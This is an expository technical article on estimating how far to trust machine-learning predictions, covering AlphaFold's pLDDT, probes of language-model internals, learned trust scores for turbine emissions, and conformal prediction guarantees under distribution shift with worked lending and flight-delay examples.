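*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains how AlphaFold learns to predict this number. A small added network takes AlphaFold's final internal values for a residue and predicts which of several bins the residue's true score falls into. The researchers trained it together with the rest of AlphaFold on the same known structures, without holding out any proteins for it. ConfidNet also did well without held-out data. A shortage of errors is less of a problem for AlphaFold than for a lender, because every residue supplies a graded target and one protein can have hundreds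 of residues.

A fair test of pLDDT uses structures released after the training data ended. On 10,795 such protein chains, pLDDT had a correlation of 0.76 with the true score. The best-fitting line was 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17, so chains with a pLDDT of 90 had a true score of about 88.6 on average. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of 0.73 across 2.76 million individual residues. pLDDT is therefore close to the true score on average, but it leaves nearly half of the variation in accuracy between residues unexplained.

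Users mostly apply two pLDDT thresholds. Above 70, the predicted backbone of the protein is generally correct. Above 90, the side chains, which branch off the backbone, also point the right way about 80% of the time. Of all the residues in human proteins, 58% pass the lower threshold and 36% pass the higher one. A low score can also mean that a region has no fixed shape to predict. pLDDT identified such disordered regions with an AUROC of 0.897, which Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues describe as competitive with the best purpose-built tools.

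### How often high scores were wrong

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with crystal structures from a six-month period in 2021 and 2022. They laid each prediction over the experimental structure and measured the distance between the predicted and experimental positions of each residue's central carbon atom. The last row compares pairs of experimental structures of the same molecule in different crystal forms.

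| pLDDT | Median error | Share off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two experiments | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The error rises steadily as pLDDT falls, as it should with a good trust score. But 86% of the residues in the study scored above 90. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, about 13% of all residues were off by more than 2 Å, and about two thirds of those scored above 90. A biologist who checked only the lower-scoring residues would miss most of the large errors.

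Part of the 10% arises because pLDDT predicts whether distances to neighbours are right, whereas the table measures position after aligning the whole protein. If AlphaFold folds two halves of a protein correctly but sets them at the wrong angle, many residues can be several ångströms out of place while their local distances are nearly perfect. Terwilliger and colleagues found a typical error of 0.1 Å in the distance between neighbouring atoms and 0.7 Å between atoms about 50 Å apart. AlphaFold has a separate learned score for the overall shape, which had a correlation of 0.85 with the true value in Jumper and colleagues' tests. That score is better suited to judging whether two halves of a protein fit together.

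To isolate local errors, Terwilliger and colleagues grafted the predicted side chains onto the experimental backbones. Among residues with pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of the side chains differed clearly from the experimental structure, and at least 7% were incompatible with the X-ray data. When they compared two experiments on the same molecule, the figures were 6% and 2%. Errors were just as common among the 733 residues that the original papers singled out for discussion, where 7% were incompatible with the data. AlphaFold also gets no information about the protein's surroundings or the small molecules that bind to it, so neither the prediction nor the score can account for them.

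The score can be too low as well. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* identified 551 human protein predictions with a long low-scoring stretch that looked like normal protein. Only 35 had an experimental structure covering enough of the stretch to check it, and some of those stretches were mostly correct. Proteins that are easy to study in the laboratory also tend to have high pLDDT, so labels are scarcest where the score is low, as they are for refused loans. Terwilliger and colleagues had the same difficulty, because only 2% of their residues scored between 70 and 80.

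Assemblies of several short chains seem to be harder. *Engineering conditional peptide self-assembly using AlphaFold* reports ten predictions for one assembly of known structure. Four had high pLDDT, but only two of the ten were correct, so at least half of the high-scoring ones were wrong. This single case doesn't give a general error rate.

### Reading a language model's internal values

For language models, an error predictor can be a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some property of an answer from the language model's internal values. Researchers have trained probes to predict whether a statement is true or whether the model is about to make something up. More recently, they have applied probes to reasoning models, which write a long text before they answer. According to *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026), Zhang and colleagues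 (2025) used probes partway through this text to predict whether the answer reached so far was correct, so that the model could stop early. Boppana and colleagues (2026) could decode the final answer from internal values well before it appeared in the text.

Training a probe for correctness requires answers already marked right or wrong. Levy and colleagues avoid this requirement by predicting whether the model would give the same answer again. They run a reasoning model ten times on each question and label each run with the share of the other runs that reached the same answer. If seven of ten runs answer 42, each of those seven gets a label of 6/9, or 0.67. They then train a copy of the model to predict this label from the text of one run. Once trained, the copy needs only one pass over existing text, instead of the repeated sampling that semantic entropy requires.

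For one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, the forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the labels. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, much larger models given the same text, reached 0.22 and 0.27 while using more than 10,000 times as much compute. The probability the small model assigned to its own final answer had a correlation of 0.21.

The researchers also compared designs on another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Training only an added output layer on the model's fixed internal values, as with a probe, gave a rank correlation of 0.48, while retraining the whole copy gave 0.57. Removing the reasoning text lowered the correlation to 0.32. Having OLMo judge its own reasoning without training worked worse than giving that reasoning to either of the larger models. This is evidence against untrained self-assessment for predicting repetition, but it doesn't show how well a model can judge whether its answer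 is right.

The forecasts also share a weakness of semantic entropy, because they rate a false answer as reliable if the model always repeats it.

A second kind of forecast, which estimates how much the answer would change if part of the question were removed, may be more useful for deciding what to trust. Levy and colleagues adapted this forecaster to predict whether a model would have answered differently without a hint from the user. On 610 test runs with unfamiliar wordings of the hint, it reached a rank correlation of 0.80, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6's 0.77. An answer that depends on a user's guess deserves less trust, even if the model would repeat it every time the guess is included.

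To see how well the forecasters handled unfamiliar tasks, the researchers trained them on two of three collections of questions and tested them on the third. They then retrained the forecasters on the third collection for at most about 600 steps. The table shows rank correlations for OLMo.

| Collection left out | Repeats, before retraining | Repeats, after | Effect of removals, before | Effect of removals, after |
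|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Before retraining, forecasts of whether the model would repeat its answer were close to useless on two of the three collections. Forecasts of the effect of removing part of the question carried over much better, possibly because the link between part of a question and its answer looks similar in logic puzzles and factual claims, while the signs of an unstable answer differ. The experiments don't test this explanation. Retraining is easy here because anyone can rerun a model to make new labels, whereas a lender would have to wait to see whether its borrowers repaid.

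### Combining several scores

A user who has a distance, a measure of disagreement and a confidence can combine them, for instance by adding them up with guessed weights. The user can instead fit the weights to past errors. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (Potts, Hackney and colleagues, 2026) shows both the benefit and the difficulty of doing this.

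They predict the nitrogen oxide emissions of 57 gas turbines, only one of which has emissions labels. An ensemble of recurrent networks, which process sensor readings in order, predicts the emissions. The researchers picked four signals by hand: the Mahalanobis distance from the training data, the total predicted uncertainty, the disagreement within the ensemble, and a confidence that the networks learn along with the emissions. The training target for this confidence is

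$$c^* = e^{-|\text{error}|/\tau}$$

which is 1 for a perfect prediction and falls towards 0 as the error grows. XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, then learns from labelled cases how to turn the four signals into an expected error. The expected error becomes a trust score from 0 to 100, which they divide into three levels.

| Turbines | Trust | Predictions | Mean emissions error | Mean distance | Mean sensor error |
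|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | High | 6,401 | 0.22 | 5.49 | 0.15 |
| Labelled | Medium | 68 | 0.77 | 7.50 | 0.46 |
| Labelled | Low | 4 | 1.11 | 8.88 | 0.17 |
| Unlabelled | High | 111,652 | unknown | 6.07 | 0.66 |
| Unlabelled | Medium | 128,825 | unknown | 6.87 | 1.34 |
| Unlabelled | Low | 9,346 | unknown | 5.95 | 1.55 |

On the labelled turbine, the emissions error and the distance from the training data both rise as trust falls, although the low-trust level contains only four predictions. On the other turbines, the low-trust predictions are on average the closest to the training data. Someone who used distance alone would have accepted many predictions that the combined score marks as doubtful. These turbines have no emissions labels, so the table can't show whether distance or the combined score is right.

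The last column offers a partial check on the trust score. The networks also forecast each turbine's sensor readings one step ahead, and the actual readings arrive almost immediately on every turbine. Potts and colleagues did not use these forecast errors to compute the trust score, yet on the unlabelled turbines the errors were more than twice as large at low trust as at high trust. So the score does seem to identify conditions that the networks model poorly, at least for sensor readings.

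The same column is a reason to be careful with the labels "high" and "low". High-trust predictions on the unlabelled turbines have a mean sensor error of 0.66. This is more than four times the error of high-trust predictions on the labelled turbine, and higher than the error of its medium-trust predictions. An operator should not assume that high trust on another turbine means a typical emissions error of 0.22.

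### Do the two models fail together?

An error predictor learns how the size of the first model's errors depends on the signals, and it keeps working on new data if that relation still holds. Suppose the labelled turbine sometimes ran at high load, where the first model predicted emissions poorly. If another turbine runs at high load most of the time but otherwise behaves the same, the first model will be less accurate on average, and the error predictor will correctly predict larger errors.

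But the relation between sensor readings and emissions may change. A turbine with a worn burner might emit more than the labelled turbine at the same readings. As with any pure concept shift, the four signals would not reflect the difference, so the expected error would be too low. Decision trees also give constant output beyond the range of their training data, so readings far outside that range get the same expected error as readings just outside it.

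pLDDT has an advantage in this respect. Proteins that biologists solved after AlphaFold's training fold by the same physics as earlier ones, so the relation between sequence and shape hasn't changed. A lender has no such assurance about borrowers. Evidence from other fields is less encouraging than the protein results. Levy and colleagues' forecasts of repetition largely failed on new kinds of question, and the combined score that Kalita and Singh fitted on one type of image corruption gained almost nothing on others.

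A lender can look for this problem by splitting its data by date instead of at random. It could train the first model on three-year loans from 2018 and 2019, train the error predictor on that model's errors on loans from 2020 and 2021, and test both on loans from 2022. The error predictor would learn from errors partly caused by a changing economy, though it might still miss kinds of change that did not occur in those years. Leaving out a whole region or type of customer tests for other shifts in the same way. Potts and colleagues could not leave out a turbine because only one had labels. Measuring emissions on a second turbine, even briefly, would show whether the high-trust predictions for that turbine are the accurate ones.

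## Can trust in a prediction be guaranteed?

An error predictor may itself be wrong, and its output doesn't show by how much. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that works with any model. It replaces each single answer with a range or set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the true label in, for example, at least 90% of cases. This share is called the *coverage*. The guarantee is the same for a poor model as for a good one, but the poor model's ranges are usually wider.

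### An interval from 99 old errors

Suppose an airline trains a model to forecast flight delays and holds out 99 past flights from training. It computes the absolute error of the model's forecast for each held-out flight and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a target of 90%, it takes the 90th smallest. If that error is 42 minutes, every new forecast gets an interval of plus or minus 42 minutes.

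The guarantee rests on *exchangeability*, which means that the 99 old flights and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among the 100 errors, ignoring ties. It is at most as large as the 90th smallest old error exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. In general, with $n$ old errors $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$ and an allowed miss rate $\alpha$,

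$$P\left(s_{\text{new}} \le s_{(k)}\right) \ge 1 - \alpha, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With nine old errors and a 90% target, $k$ is 9, so the largest error sets the width. With eight errors, $k$ is still 9, but there is no ninth error, so the interval has to be infinite. This version is called *split* conformal prediction because it splits the labelled data between training and calibration.

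The 90% is also an average over the different sets of 99 flights the airline could have held out. The true coverage differs from set to set, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and about one set in six gives less than 87%. With 999 flights, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

An interval of plus or minus 42 minutes for every flight doesn't help a dispatcher decide which forecasts to doubt. To get intervals of different widths, the airline can use an error predictor and divide each old error by the error it expected for that flight. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2.1, a new flight with an expected error of 10 minutes gets plus or minus 21 minutes, and one with an expected error of 60 minutes gets plus or minus 126. The guarantee holds even if the error predictor is poor, as long as the airline did not train it on the same 99 flights. But the ranking of the flights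 comes entirely from the error predictor, because conformal prediction multiplies every expected error by the same number.

### How well each answer fits

For a classifier, one can score a possible answer by 1 minus the probability that the model gives it, so that a higher score means a worse fit. The *conformal p-value* of an answer $y$ compares its score with the scores of the true answers in the old cases:

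$$p(x, y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x, y)\}}{n + 1}$$

Take the loan applicant with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and suppose the lender has 99 ended loans for calibration.

| Outcome | Model's probability | Score | Old loans with at least this score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repays on time | 0.67 | 0.33 | 54 | 0.55 |
| Repays late | 0.24 | 0.76 | 11 | 0.12 |
| Defaults | 0.09 | 0.91 | 3 | 0.04 |

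The 90% set contains every outcome with a p-value above 0.10, which here are repayment on time and late repayment. It excludes default because only three of the 99 old loans ended in an outcome that the model had rated at least as unlikely as default is rated here.

A p-value of 0.55 means that the outcome fits the model about as well as a typical true outcome did, not that the chance of repayment on time is 55%. The guarantee is that the true answer gets a p-value of $\epsilon$ or less with a probability of at most $\epsilon$. As with Papernot and McDaniel's credibility score, low p-values for all the answers suggest that the input is unlike the old cases. However, this works only if the underlying score responds to unfamiliar inputs. A ReLU network that is 99.9% confident about an input very far from the old cases gives its answer a score of 0.001 and therefore a p-value near 1.

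The size of the set also indicates how far to trust the model, but a very large set may be useless. Gauthier, a researcher at the French institute Inria, gives the example of a diagnostic tool that lists 15 possible diseases at 99% coverage and about five at 98%. His *backward conformal prediction* starts from the largest set the doctor can handle, such as three diseases, and calculates the confidence level it supports. The method replaces p-values with *e-values*, a measure of evidence that stays valid when the user picks the confidence level after seeing the data.

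### The promise is an average

Suppose 97% of an airline's flights are daytime flights and 3% are overnight, both in the calibration data and afterwards. If the intervals cover 92% of the daytime flights and 25% of the overnight ones, the total coverage is $0.97 \times 0.92 + 0.03 \times 0.25$, or 90%. The guarantee holds, even though three out of four intervals for overnight flights miss the true value.

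*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a model has memorised the answers for 90% of a population and learned nothing about the rest. Its prediction sets can reach 90% coverage by including the true answer for everyone it has memorised and for nobody else.

The guarantee can also fail for someone who acts only on the clearest predictions. Suppose a lender's model predicts whether each of 1,000 applicants will repay or default, and its prediction sets have 90% coverage. The set contains both outcomes for 400 applicants and one outcome for the other 600. A set with both outcomes can't be wrong, so all 100 misses are among the 600 single answers. About 17% of those answers are wrong, more than the 10% a lender might expect from 90% coverage.

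Barber and colleagues showed in 2021, building on earlier results, that no method can guarantee 90% coverage at every input without either making assumptions about the data or producing useless intervals. When inputs vary continuously, a method with this guarantee for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite average width at almost every input. No past case has exactly the same input as the new one, so the data can't rule out that the labels behave quite differently at that input.

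Coverage can be guaranteed for groups. The airline can calibrate overnight flights separately, which gives them their own 90% guarantee and a much wider interval. But a finite interval requires at least nine overnight flights, and 99 held-out flights would contain only about three. The airline would need about 300 held-out flights to expect nine, and even then the largest of the nine errors would set the width.

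### Reweighting for a new mix of inputs

If the share of overnight flights rises from 3% to 32%, as in the mixed set that Fariha and colleagues used, the same intervals cover only 71% of all flights. This is a covariate shift, and Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to correct for it. Each old case gets a weight equal to how much more common its kind of input has become:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

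The threshold is then the smallest $q$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x)} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $x$ is the new input. An old overnight flight gets a weight of 0.32/0.03, or 10.7, and an old daytime flight 0.68/0.97, or 0.70. The large errors of the overnight flights now count for more, so the interval widens until it covers 90% of the new mix. This is again an average, and overnight flights may still fare worse than daytime ones.

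The correction reduces precision. By a common rule of thumb, the effective number of cases is $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. For 970 daytime and 30 overnight flights, that is about 257, so the 1,000 old flights give about as much precision as a quarter as many would without the correction.

The weights also require three conditions that an airline may not meet. First, the relation between input and delay must be the same as before. Second, every kind of new flight must have occurred in the calibration data. Fariha and colleagues' training data had no overnight flights, so it would fail this condition whatever the weights. Third, the ratio must be known. In practice, people usually estimate it, for example by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and the guarantee becomes approximate.

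### Two deployments that look the same

No trust score can detect a pure concept shift without new labels, but a conformal set that lists every possible answer will still contain the true one. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels are needed to keep this guarantee with sets small enough to be useful.

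They require 90% coverage within each true class. For a lender, this means that of all the applicants who will default, at least 90% have "default" in their set. Suppose 20% of new applicants are salaried, and the model gives each of them a 5% chance of default. The others are self-employed, and the model gives them 40% or more. Now consider two worlds with the same old loans and the same new applications:

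- No salaried applicant defaults, and self-employed defaulters make up 5% of all applicants. The lender can cover every defaulter by listing "default" wherever the model gives it at least 40%.
- The same self-employed applicants default, but so does every salaried applicant, perhaps because the main employer in town has closed. Four out of five defaulters are now salaried.

In the town with the closed employer, the lender must list "default" for at least 87.5% of salaried applicants. Self-employed defaulters are 20% of all defaulters there, so even if the sets cover all of them, they must also cover 70 of the remaining 80 percentage points to reach 90%. Any rule that uses no new labels produces the same sets in both towns. If the rule is safe in both, then in the town where salaried applicants repay, it lists both "repay" and "default" for about seven in eight of these applicants, who are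 the lender's safest. This adds an average of at least 0.175 needless labels per applicant.

More unlabelled applications don't help, because they give a more precise picture of the applicants but don't show who defaults. The argument places no limits on how the data can change, so an assumption about the change can restore the guarantee. Under a pure covariate shift, salaried applicants would default as rarely as before, which rules out the example of the town whose employer closed.

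Han and colleagues also measured coverage on real shifts, with a target of 90%. The table compares one threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each class. All thresholds were computed from old labels.

| Shift | Average coverage, one threshold | Worst class, one threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| Human actions, another dataset and sensor | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
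| Clip art to photographs | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% |
| Sketches to photographs | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% |

Average coverage of 98.1% can hide a class with coverage of only 19.2%. Using a separate threshold for each class fixed most of that failure but did not help when the sensor changed. On the sketches, separate thresholds helped the worst class, but the average set grew from 4.9 labels to 13.9, and coverage of the weakest tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%. These outcomes could not have been predicted from the old thresholds.

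### How many fresh labels are enough

When no assumption about the shift is safe, Han and colleagues propose collecting new labels from every class. Their method sorts the new scores within a class and picks a threshold high enough that, with probability $1 - \delta$, all $K$ classes reach their target at once. A finite threshold takes at least

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(\delta / 2K)}{\ln(1 - \alpha)}$$

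labels per class. With 60 classes, a 90% target and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in all. A lender with two classes needs 42 of each. If 5% of borrowers default, it takes about 840 finished loans on average to collect 42 defaults.

These numbers are enough for a finite threshold but not for a tight one. If the scores vary continuously, $2\ln(2K/\delta)/\eta^2$ labels per class are enough to keep each class's coverage within $\eta$ of its target. For the lender, a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 3,500 labels per class. Halving the margin requires four times as many, while increasing the number of classes from 2 to 60 requires less than twice as many per class. Han and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better, in the sense that the number of labels per class must grow in proportion to $\log K / \varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the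 allowed error in the thresholds. The proof assumes that every class has the same number of labels, fixed in advance.

The strict guarantee also makes the sets larger. In the test on human actions with new people, its sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary per-class calibration when both used the same 79 labels per class, and 2.25 times as large with 149. Ordinary calibration gives no joint guarantee for all classes, and it can do worse with a small batch of new labels than with a large batch of old ones. With 19 new labels per class, it covered the weakest tenth of classes less well than it did with the old labels, and it needed about 42 to do better.

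### Adjusting after every label

When labels keep arriving, one can adjust the sets continually instead of assuming anything about the shift. In the version that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, the allowed miss rate itself moves. Let $\alpha_t$ be the rate used for prediction $t$, and let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 if not. Then

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

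With a target miss rate of 10% and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.001. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set includes every answer and can't miss, and if it exceeds 1, the set is empty and always misses. So $\alpha_t$ can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up the updates shows that after $T$ predictions, the average miss rate is within $(1 + \gamma)/(\gamma T)$ of the target. After 10,000 predictions, that bound is about 1 percentage point, however the data changes.

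This guarantee is an average over time, so good periods can offset bad ones. A method that lists every possible answer nine times out of ten and none the tenth time would meet a 90% target exactly.

Delay weakens the guarantee considerably. Suppose each label arrives only after $d$ further predictions. After $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, misses from before that moment keep arriving and push it lower still. The same addition then gives, for the $S$ predictions whose labels have arrived,

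$$\left|\text{miss rate} - \alpha\right| \le \frac{1}{\gamma S} + \frac{d+1}{S}$$

A lender that grants 500 loans a month and waits a year for each label has $d = 6{,}000$. To bring the last term down to 1 percentage point, it would need 600,000 labels, or a hundred years of lending. This is a worst-case bound, and far fewer labels would be enough in a stable economy. The bound also doesn't cover the latest 6,000 loans, which are the ones the lender is worried about.

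If the miss rate suddenly jumps from 10% to 30%, the lender makes 6,000 predictions at that rate before receiving the first label that reflects the change. With $\gamma = 0.01$, about 50 of the late labels bring $\alpha_t$ down to 0. The rest of the backlog arrives over a year and lowers $\alpha_t$ to about −12, and it takes two more years of hits to bring it back up. For those three years, every set would contain every outcome. A $\gamma$ a hundred times smaller would largely prevent this, but the term $1/(\gamma S)$ would then need a hundred times as many labels to shrink to the same size.

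### Auditing an old model with new labels

Zhou and colleagues use a small batch of new labels to find where an old model fails. They train an error predictor, the *audit model*, on half of the batch to estimate the chance that the old model is right on a given input. Its features include the old model's confidence, distances from the training data and a version of the Jiang trust score. Because the audit model learns from new labels, it can detect a concept shift.

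The main version uses the audit model's estimate as the new probability of the old model's answer and divides the remaining probability among the other classes according to the old model's past confusions. It then calibrates the prediction sets on the other half of the labels in the usual way, which guarantees average coverage even if the audit model is useless.

The researchers tested this on artificial data with five classes, where the labels of 10% of new cases had become much noisier. A case is "hard" if the old model has at most a 50% chance of being right about it.

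| Method | New labels | Coverage, all | Coverage, hard | Set size, hard | Set size, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200 | 89.4% | 45.1% | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Retrained model | 200 | 88.8% | 81.1% | 3.80 | 3.77 |
| Audited model | 200 | 90.3% | 66.8% | 3.07 | 1.66 |
| Old model | 2,000 | 90.0% | 46.5% | 1.44 | 1.16 |
| Retrained model | 2,000 | 90.1% | 69.7% | 2.71 | 2.16 |
| Audited model | 2,000 | 90.2% | 86.8% | 4.00 | 1.26 |

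All the methods' sets include the true class about 90% of the time on average, but the old model's sets miss it in more than half of the hard cases. With 200 labels, the retrained model covers the hard cases best, but only by listing nearly four of the five classes for easy and hard cases alike. With 2,000 labels, the audited model lists four classes for hard cases and little more than one for easy ones. A set of four classes out of five barely narrows down the answer, but its size is a correct sign that the user should not rely on the model there. Zhou and colleagues report a similar pattern on microscope images of tissue, where 10% of the new images came from a second hospital.

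Another version guarantees coverage for groups of cases with low or high audit scores. The guarantee applies to the groups the audit model forms, which may differ from the truly hard and easy cases. If a truly hard group makes up 10% of cases and the audit model puts 2% of all cases in the wrong group, the guaranteed coverage for the truly hard group drops from 90% to 68%.

The calibration labels also have to come from the same population as the predictions that follow. Zhou and colleagues motivate their work partly with fraud, where tactics keep changing. If fraud labels take months to arrive, the audit covers tactics from months ago, which may differ from current ones.

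### Accepting only some of the answers

A user who accepts some predictions and rejects others needs a guarantee about the accepted ones. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides one for people who use a model to label a large dataset. The user asks for an error rate of at most 5% among accepted labels, and the method accepts as many labels as it can within that limit.

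An expert labels a random sample from the dataset, which shows where the model was wrong. The p-value of a new machine label is roughly the share of those errors in which the model's confidence was higher than it is for the new label. Unlike the p-values above, a small one is a reason to trust the label, because few known errors had higher confidence.

Suppose the expert checks 999 labels and finds 99 wrong, and 10,000 labels remain. About 1,000 of those should be wrong. If the 7,000 labels with the smallest p-values all have p-values of at most 0.35, about 35% of the wrong labels, or 350, are among them, and 350 out of 7,000 is 5%. The method accepts the largest group that passes this test. With $n$ checked labels, of which $n_0$ are wrong, and $m$ labels to judge, it accepts the $j$ smallest p-values for the largest $j$ with

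$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{\alpha\,j\,(n+1)}{m\,(n_0+1)}$$

Huang and colleagues prove that the expected error rate among accepted labels is then at most $\alpha$ if the checked and unchecked cases are independent draws from the same distribution. The table shows averages over 1,000 repetitions.

| Task | Model | Target | Errors, all labels | Errors, accepted labels | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
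| ImageNet photographs | ResNet-34 | 10% | 26.7% | 9.8% | 64.6% |
| Medical exam questions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10% | 40.4% | 9.9% | 21.1% |
| General knowledge questions | Qwen3-32B | 10% | 21.4% | 10.0% | 72.4% |
| Mathematics problems | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 5% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 94.9% |
| Mathematics problems | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5% | 6.2% | 4.8% | 47.6% |

The last two models are almost equally accurate, but the method accepts twice as many answers from one as from the other. The guarantee holds for any uncertainty score, but the acceptance rate depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. On ImageNet, the energy score separated them poorly, so the method found far fewer of the correct labels than it did using softmax confidence.

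The factor $(n+1)/(n_0+1)$ matters most for accurate models. Without it, the standard procedure in effect multiplies the target by the model's error rate, which for Qwen3-4B-Thinking lowers the target from 5% to 0.26%. The procedure then accepted only 0.4% of that model's correct answers, compared with 95% when the factor was included.

The guarantee still limits only the expected error rate, so a single batch can exceed that rate, and it doesn't identify which accepted labels are wrong. Its main assumption is easy to meet in labelling, because an expert can check a random sample of the same dataset straight away. A lender can check only old loans, so the guarantee no longer holds if new loans differ from them.

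### Labels from a simulator

Simulating the future can avoid the wait. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for test pilots, who fly manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. The pilot needs a warning before the aircraft becomes unsafe, which in the paper's example means a sideways acceleration of at least 0.5 g.

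The researchers simulated a rudder manoeuvre with randomly varied aircraft parameters until they had 50 unsafe flights, along with many safe ones. During a flight, a linear model uses the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. The monitor then scores the predicted state $y$ by comparing its nearest neighbours among the simulated unsafe states $U$ and safe states $V$:

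$$s(y) = \min_{u \in U}\|y - u\|^2 - \min_{v \in V}\|y - v\|^2$$

A low score means danger. To calibrate the alarm, the researchers score each of the 50 unsafe states against the other 49 and the safe ones. If the pilot accepts a miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest of these scores, since $51 \times 0.9$ rounds up to 46. The alarm sounds whenever the current score is at or below the threshold. The pilot can also watch a conformal p-value that rises with the risk. With 50 unsafe flights, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%, unless the alarm always sounds.

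In tests with 10 simulated calibration sets and 500 further flights, the monitor's miss rate stayed below the guaranteed limit. At the same miss rate, it gave fewer false alarms than versions without the prediction step. A simpler rule that checked the predicted sideways acceleration directly did better still, but such a rule requires an explicit definition of "unsafe".

The guarantee limits missed dangers but not false alarms, so the number of false alarms depends on the quality of the score. The score is a difference between distances, and like other such scores, it can make a state far from every simulated flight look clearly safe. Most importantly, the guarantee holds only if the real aircraft behaves like a random draw from the simulated ones, and the researchers have so far tested the monitor only in simulation.

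## How is a trust score checked before the labels arrive?

A trust score that worked on last year's loans may fail on this year's, and the lender will wait months for this year's labels. Until then, the lender can estimate the model's accuracy from unlabelled applications, watch those applications for changes, look for early signs of trouble in the loans, or pay for a few true labels. Most of these methods evaluate predictions in batches, so to check the trust score, the lender has to apply them separately to predictions with high and low scores. If the score is useful, the high-scoring predictions should have clearly fewer errors.

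### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a model's confidence is calibrated, the average confidence across its predictions is an estimate of its accuracy. Three predictions with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 should include 2.3 right answers on average, so the estimated accuracy is 77%. The same calculation works for part of a batch. If the lender accepts only the first two predictions, the expected error rate is 15%.

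A lender could draw a curve of error rate against acceptance rate this way, but the curve would not test the confidence, because the calculation assumes that the confidence is right. It would also favor confidence over any other trust score. If two predictions have confidences $c_i > c_j$, and these are treated as the true chances of being right, then $i$ is right and $j$ wrong with probability $c_i(1 - c_j)$, which is larger than the probability of the reverse, $c_j(1 - c_i)$. Ranking by confidence therefore always gets the best estimated AUROC, even if another score would do better on the real labels.

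*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates accuracy by counting cases instead of averaging confidences. The method uses old labelled cases to find a threshold $t$ such that the share of those cases with confidence above $t$ equals the model's accuracy on them. The estimated accuracy on new cases is then the share of them with confidence above $t$. Suppose a model was right on 80% of the old loans, and its confidence was above 0.65 on 80% of all the old loans, so $t$ is 0.65. Two of the three new predictions have confidence above 0.65, so the estimate is 67%, compared with 77% from averaging confidences.

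Counting the predictions above a threshold doesn't require calibrated confidences, because a uniformly overconfident model gets a higher threshold. Garg and colleagues tested the method on data shifts including corrupted images, newly collected versions of old datasets and unfamiliar subgroups. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

Neither method responds to a pure concept shift. Suppose 1,000 new applications are half salaried, with confidences around 0.95, and half self-employed, with confidences around 0.75. The average confidence is 0.85 and 85% of the applications are above the threshold, so both methods estimate an accuracy of 85%. If the old relation between applications and repayment still holds, the model gets about 850 right. Now suppose a large employer has closed and the model is right on only 65% of salaried applicants. It gets 325 salaried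 and 375 self-employed applicants right, an accuracy of 70%. Both estimates are still 85%, because the applications and their confidences are the same.

NannyML, an open-source monitoring tool, uses calibrated probabilities to estimate accuracy, precision and recall. Solozobov (2026) objects in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that concept shift damages the calibration these estimates depend on. The estimates are then typically too high when the operator most needs accurate ones.

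Correcting the calibration first would help, but that can require knowing the accuracy. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, studies models that classify each item in a network partly from its neighbours, such as accounts linked by payments. In a simplified two-class version, a prediction with raw score gap $t$ has

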